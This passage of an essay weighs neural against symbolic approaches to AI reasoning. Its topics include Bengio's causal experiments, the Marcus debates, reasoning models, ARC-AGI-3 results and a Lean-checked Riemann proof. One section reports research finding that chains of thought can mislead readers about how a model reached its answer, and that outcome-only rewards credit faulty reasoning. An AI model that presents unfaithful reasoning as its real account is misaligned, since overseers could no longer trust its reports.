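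One of their examples is rain (*A*) and open umbrellas (*B*). Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If the climate changes so that it rains on half of all days, but people's habits stay the same, a model that learns the chance of rain and then the chance of an umbrella given the weather only has to relearn the 20%. A model that learns the chance of an umbrella first and then the chance of rain has to relearn three numbers: the chance of an umbrella rises from 26% to 50%, the chance of rain given an umbrella from 69% to 90%, and the chance of rain given no umbrella from about 3% to 10%.

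The gap grows with the number of values, *N*, that each variable can take. If *A* causes *B* and only *P*(*A*) changes, the correct model relearns *N* − 1 free parameters. The reversed model may have to relearn both *P*(*B*) and *P*(*A* | *B*):

(*N* − 1) + *N*(*N* − 1) = *N*² − 1

With ten values, that is 9 parameters against as many as 99.

Bengio and colleagues ran this ten-value case 10,000 times. The correct model typically adapted faster, and the difference was greatest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data the reversed model caught up, so in this case a small sample is more useful than a large one for identifying the cause. They then had the learner start with a 50% probability that *A* causes *B*. After each change, the learner raised or lowered this probability according to which model had predicted the new data better. The probability approached 100% within 500 rounds.

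The researchers gave the learner the two variables, whereas a robot with a camera gets pixels and has to find the variables first. They also tested a version of that problem in which the learner had to unmix two signals, but it had only a single angle to learn. They describe their settings as "very simple". The advantage also shrinks if the change affects *P*(*B* | *A*) instead of *P*(*A*).

### Closer to symbols

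In Bengio's July 2021 lecture at the University of California, San Diego, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (2021), "Future DL" had become "DL 2.0" and the proposals looked more symbolic. One slide is headed "Discrete, symbolic, abstract concepts". Bengio suggested that modules should exchange messages from a fixed codebook, so that one module could replace another as easily as one noun replaces another in a sentence. In a small test of visual reasoning, rounding the messages to the nearest code raised a transformer's accuracy on questions about two objects from 76% to 88%.

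Another design, the neural production system, has a working memory and a set of learned rules. At each step, the rules compete and the one selected changes one item in memory. When the system was trained on short arithmetic expressions, its rules came to match addition, subtraction and multiplication. Conway-Smith and West use rules of this kind to model System 1, whereas Bengio uses them for System 2.

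These were still toy problems, and nobody had combined the parts in one system. The first of seven open questions at the end of the lecture was how a system could learn at the same time its variables, its causal mechanisms and how to reason with them.

### The debate with Marcus

Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019, twelve days after the keynote. Smith (2020) reports in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* that they found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. A year later, Marcus described the question as whether "big data and deep learning alone" are enough for AGI (Synced, *The Debate of the Next Decade*, 2020). Bengio agreed that existing methods plus more data would probably not be enough. But according to gigasquid's summary, Bengio thought deep learning could reach AGI within its own paradigm, while Marcus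 thought it needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines.

The argument then turned to what "deep learning" means. The organisers' page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists the posts that followed. Marcus published one on 26 December, subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio replied the same day. On 27 December Marcus answered that a research programme is not a set of techniques, and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning. Marcus was still writing about terminology on 1 January. He later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be "neurologically based".

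If that is the only commitment, Marcus has reason to complain, because deep learning could absorb almost any technique and nobody could show that it had failed. He also points out that in 2015 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton ended an article in *Nature* by calling for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. Yet Bengio's later designs mostly follow that proposal, since their variables are vectors and the networks learn the operations on them. In the keynote's abstract, Bengio calls the discovery of abstract concepts an old goal of deep learning. He had moved towards the abilities that Marcus wanted, but much less towards symbolic machinery.

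### Learned or built in?

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun reserved the word "hybrid" for systems with a symbolic module that people design and that ordinary network training can't adjust. By that definition, a network that learns to manipulate symbols is not a hybrid. They favour the view that symbols such as words and maps are largely cultural inventions, which people learn to use as they learn other skills. On that view, a machine could learn them too, and a built-in module would force all its reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. Bengio also wants a bottleneck, but a learned one, because he thinks that handling a few variables at a time lets people cope with new situations.

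In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus argues that a learned hybrid is still a hybrid, because how a system acquired its machinery is separate from how that machinery works. He accepts that machines might learn to manipulate symbols, but thinks it more likely that people are born with the ability. He complains that Browning and LeCun ignore the evidence from infants. He also asks why they object to building in symbols when LeCun's own image networks owe their success to a built-in constraint.

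The last point is a good one, and Bengio would be unlikely to dispute it, since his programme consists of choosing what to build in. His neural production system shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a hybrid. People designed its memory and its procedure of applying one rule at a time, but the network learned the rules. Marcus would probably call it a hybrid, while Browning and LeCun probably would not.

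Marcus sorts systems into three groups: those with symbolic machinery from the start, such as programming languages; those that can acquire it through training; and those that can't. He put the deep learning of 2022 in the third group, partly because Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Better networks could overturn that judgement, though they wouldn't settle the dispute over the word "hybrid".

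## What reasoning models show about the mapping

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Models trained to do this, called reasoning models, are slow, take one step at a time and work in words, all of which Kahneman associates with System 2. But they are also neural networks, which Marcus matches to System 1.

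### How written steps add computation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, the same number for a hard question as for an easy one. If it has to give 17 × 24 immediately, it must finish the multiplication within those layers. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340", the 340 becomes part of its input and the next pass can start from there. It then writes "17 × 4 = 68" and only has to add. A network with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens before answering can carry out roughly

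*L* × *T*

operations in sequence, instead of *L*. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is a million. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that the difference can be fundamental. Given enough written steps, such a network can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including some that are probably impossible for it to answer immediately. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

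In 2022 researchers obtained chains of thought by showing a model worked examples or asking it to think step by step. Reasoning models learn to produce them through reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described in detail when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The model writes a group of chains for the same problem, and a simple program gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each chain more or less likely in proportion to

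*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

where sd is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight chains reach 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two correct chains score +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Nobody marks the steps in between, so a chain that reaches 408 by faulty arithmetic gets the same credit as a sound one. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without any human-written chains. Its score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

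The program that gives the rewards is symbolic, much like the programs that generated AlphaGeometry's training examples, but it is not used after training. The trained network is slow even though it contains no explicit rules for reasoning, so a slow system need not be a symbolic one. Its representations are mixed, because the written steps are discrete symbols while the layers that produce them work on patterns of many numbers. A longer chain takes more computation, but nobody has shown that it involves anything like the effort a person feels when doing mental arithmetic.

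Two months after o1's release, Bengio (2024), in *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, described it as a form of AI with "internal deliberation", the phrase he also used for System 2. He pointed to AIME, where o1 scored 83% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o about 13%, and thought AI might be close to human-level reasoning. But o1 struggled with complex planning, and he considered it only a first step.

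A chain of thought partly resembles Bengio's consciousness prior, since a large hidden state produces a few words, which then influence everything that follows. But DeepSeek changed the training of a large language model of fairly standard design, without needing his competing modules or sparse graph of variables. Bengio's goal of deliberation within deep learning looks much more attainable than it did in 2019, though the designs he proposed contributed little to that progress.

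### Trick questions and the Tower of Hanoi

Before reasoning models existed, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave language models semantic illusions and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems like the bat and ball. Semantic illusions are questions with a false assumption that is easy to miss, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3 made the mistakes that people make when they trust their intuition, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, reported the same pattern and tested how hard the intuitive answers were to change.

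The newer models often wrote out their reasoning, but in the version published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2023, they stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from doing so. Written reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement, because their immediate answers had improved too. That resembles a chess master's intuition more than a beginner's deliberation, although trick questions of this kind are common online and the models had probably read many of them.

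Apple researchers tried a harder test in June 2025, in a paper called *The Illusion of Thinking*. Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

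*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 32,767 with fifteen. The procedure is the same for every size, so someone who understands it only needs more time for a larger puzzle. The reasoning models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and giving them the procedure did not help much.

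Critics raised two objections. First, the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, a fifteen-disk solution needs about 330,000, so no model could have written it out. Second, the paper also used a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

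In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the replies to Apple weak and notes that the most widely shared one was AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. The river puzzle is still impossible, though. The objection about length only partly succeeds, because eight disks need about 2,550 tokens at the same rate, well within the limit, and models were already failing there.

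The result may no longer hold for the best models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that it came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. This is only his assertion, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Given what such models have since done in mathematics, his claim is probably right.

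Marcus cites a newer study of the same puzzle by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz at Tufts University. They compared networks that control a robot from images and instructions with a hybrid that passes planning to a symbolic program. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. This is good evidence for symbolic planning in robots, but weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the study's networks were robot controllers.

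### Whether the written steps matter

A person who writes out 340 + 68 normally uses those numbers to reach 408. If a model does not use its written steps this way, its resemblance to System 2 may be superficial. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Bengio (2025), argue that the steps can mislead anyone who reads them as an account of how the model reached its answer.

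Quanta Magazine describes several experiments on this question. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots have no content, but each one gives the network another pass through its layers, so some of the benefit of a chain of thought must come from the extra computation. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. A model the group trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

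Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied larger open models on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had little causal effect on the answer, while the rest did affect it. Removing half of the low-effect steps barely reduced accuracy. A calculation that needs its intermediate results, like a long multiplication, also differs from a task that a model can do with dots in place of written steps. The written steps are best regarded as a mixture of working and padding that a reader can't easily tell apart.

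Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought works like muttering to yourself to jog your memory, and a reasoning model would be a System 1 machine that keeps improving its own prompts. Bubeck, by contrast, says that the model reasons as a person would. AI companies do not publish the raw chains of thought from their best models, so outside researchers mostly have to test smaller ones.

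### Tools and home-made notation

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that the success of these models supports hybrids because the leading systems were no longer pure neural networks. OpenAI's o3 could write a Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. For a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, a network only has to write a dozen lines of code, and the interpreter produces all 1,023 moves without error. Marcus notes that Apple had not allowed code, and that another group got much better results on such puzzles by letting o3 use it.

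The essay's main evidence is the performance of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The model scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them. The tools included web search as well as Python, so some of the gain may have come from looking things up. Marcus also counts longer thinking as partly symbolic because he understands it to use classical methods of repeating and combining attempts. This is not convincing for a single chain of thought, in which a network just reads its own output. If that counts as symbolic, it is hard to imagine a successful system that would be evidence against his view.

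The argument about Python is much stronger. A Python interpreter is explicit symbolic machinery that engineers added deliberately, and it makes the whole system more reliable. It fits even the narrow definition of a hybrid that Browning and LeCun proposed, since people designed it and training does not alter it. Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he described deep learning as one tool among many.

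But the roles here are the reverse of those in the Kahneman analogy. The neural network does all the slow work of understanding the problem, choosing a method and writing the program, while the symbolic part runs in a fraction of a second. A person using a pocket calculator divides the work in the same way, and nobody would call the calculator that person's System 2. Marcus adds that the network still writes faulty code for unfamiliar problems because it depends on similarity to its training examples. If so, the weakness is in the network's deliberation, and adding an interpreter does not fix it.

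A second claim of vindication came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the model builds and manipulates symbolic models of its surroundings. The evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

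According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which was an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. This looks a lot like what Marcus has been asking for since 2001. A mechanism's length is a variable, 3 is the value bound to it, and "extend" is an operation that would work equally well on another mechanism.

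It is less clear how much the notation contributed. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, the ordinary code that connects a model to its task. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
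|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model did almost perfectly at every setting. So the largest gain came from preserving a state that outsiders can't inspect and that may or may not be symbolic. ARC Prize did not test requiring the model to write its notes in plain English, which would be the direct way to find out whether the shorthand matters. The harness is symbolic code, but it stores and returns material without working out anything about the game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already shown with an earlier model that the harness can still make a great difference.

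In a separate setup, the model could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Here a neural network clearly wrote symbolic models of the world.

Marcus called this verdict very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is. Defenders of deep learning can reply that their prediction came true. Browning and LeCun had said that networks could learn to use symbols as people do, and nobody gave Astra its shorthand. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", but the model invents its shorthand for each game, so the shorthand is not manually crafted. Marcus still counts a system as a hybrid if it learned its symbols, so both sides can claim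 Astra as support. They disagree more sharply about Python, because people built it and the model only learned to use it.

### Proofs with and without a checker

The year after DeepMind's hybrids reached silver-medal standard, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without a proof assistant and within the contestants' time limit, and human graders marked the proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bubeck, who told Quanta Magazine that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean," said this model also worked without a proof assistant.

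These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that abstract reasoning requires a separate symbolic engine during the reasoning itself. Symbolic programs may well have helped train the models, and the networks may have learned an internal equivalent of variables. But on the plain reading of Marcus's mapping, a network alone should not have been able to achieve these results.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, used a symbolic program. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude over several months and released it on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for human readers. The Lean community certified it the next day.

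A one-line example shows what Lean does:

`example (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that two whole numbers give the same sum in either order, and the part after it names a known theorem that proves this. Lean checks that the theorem, applied to *a* and *b*, gives exactly the stated result. If the last two letters are swapped, the theorem gives *b* + *a* = *a* + *b* instead, and Lean rejects the line. Lean also has procedures that fill in routine steps, but they don't find the main argument. Here Claude found it, with Alpöge guiding the approach.

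Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is short or illuminating. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said most of the original proof was probably unnecessary. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. A proof assistant also can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted that question shortly before, as one of four, and answering it takes someone who understands both versions.

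This division of labour resembles the one Smolensky imagined in 1988, in which a network proposes steps and a rule-follower checks them. Smolensky's network worked by intuition, though, whereas months of guided work on a proof is deliberation by any ordinary standard. Lean provided certainty that the proof was correct. Without it, mathematicians would have had no good reason to believe millions of lines that nobody could read.

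Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, written two days after the release, gives much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics already written in Lean. Marcus thinks the achievement may not generalise, because biology and business have nothing comparable, and likens it to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. He is right about checking, since a wrong diagnosis does not produce an error message. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use for ordinary writing and programming. Human guidance is not always essential either. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.
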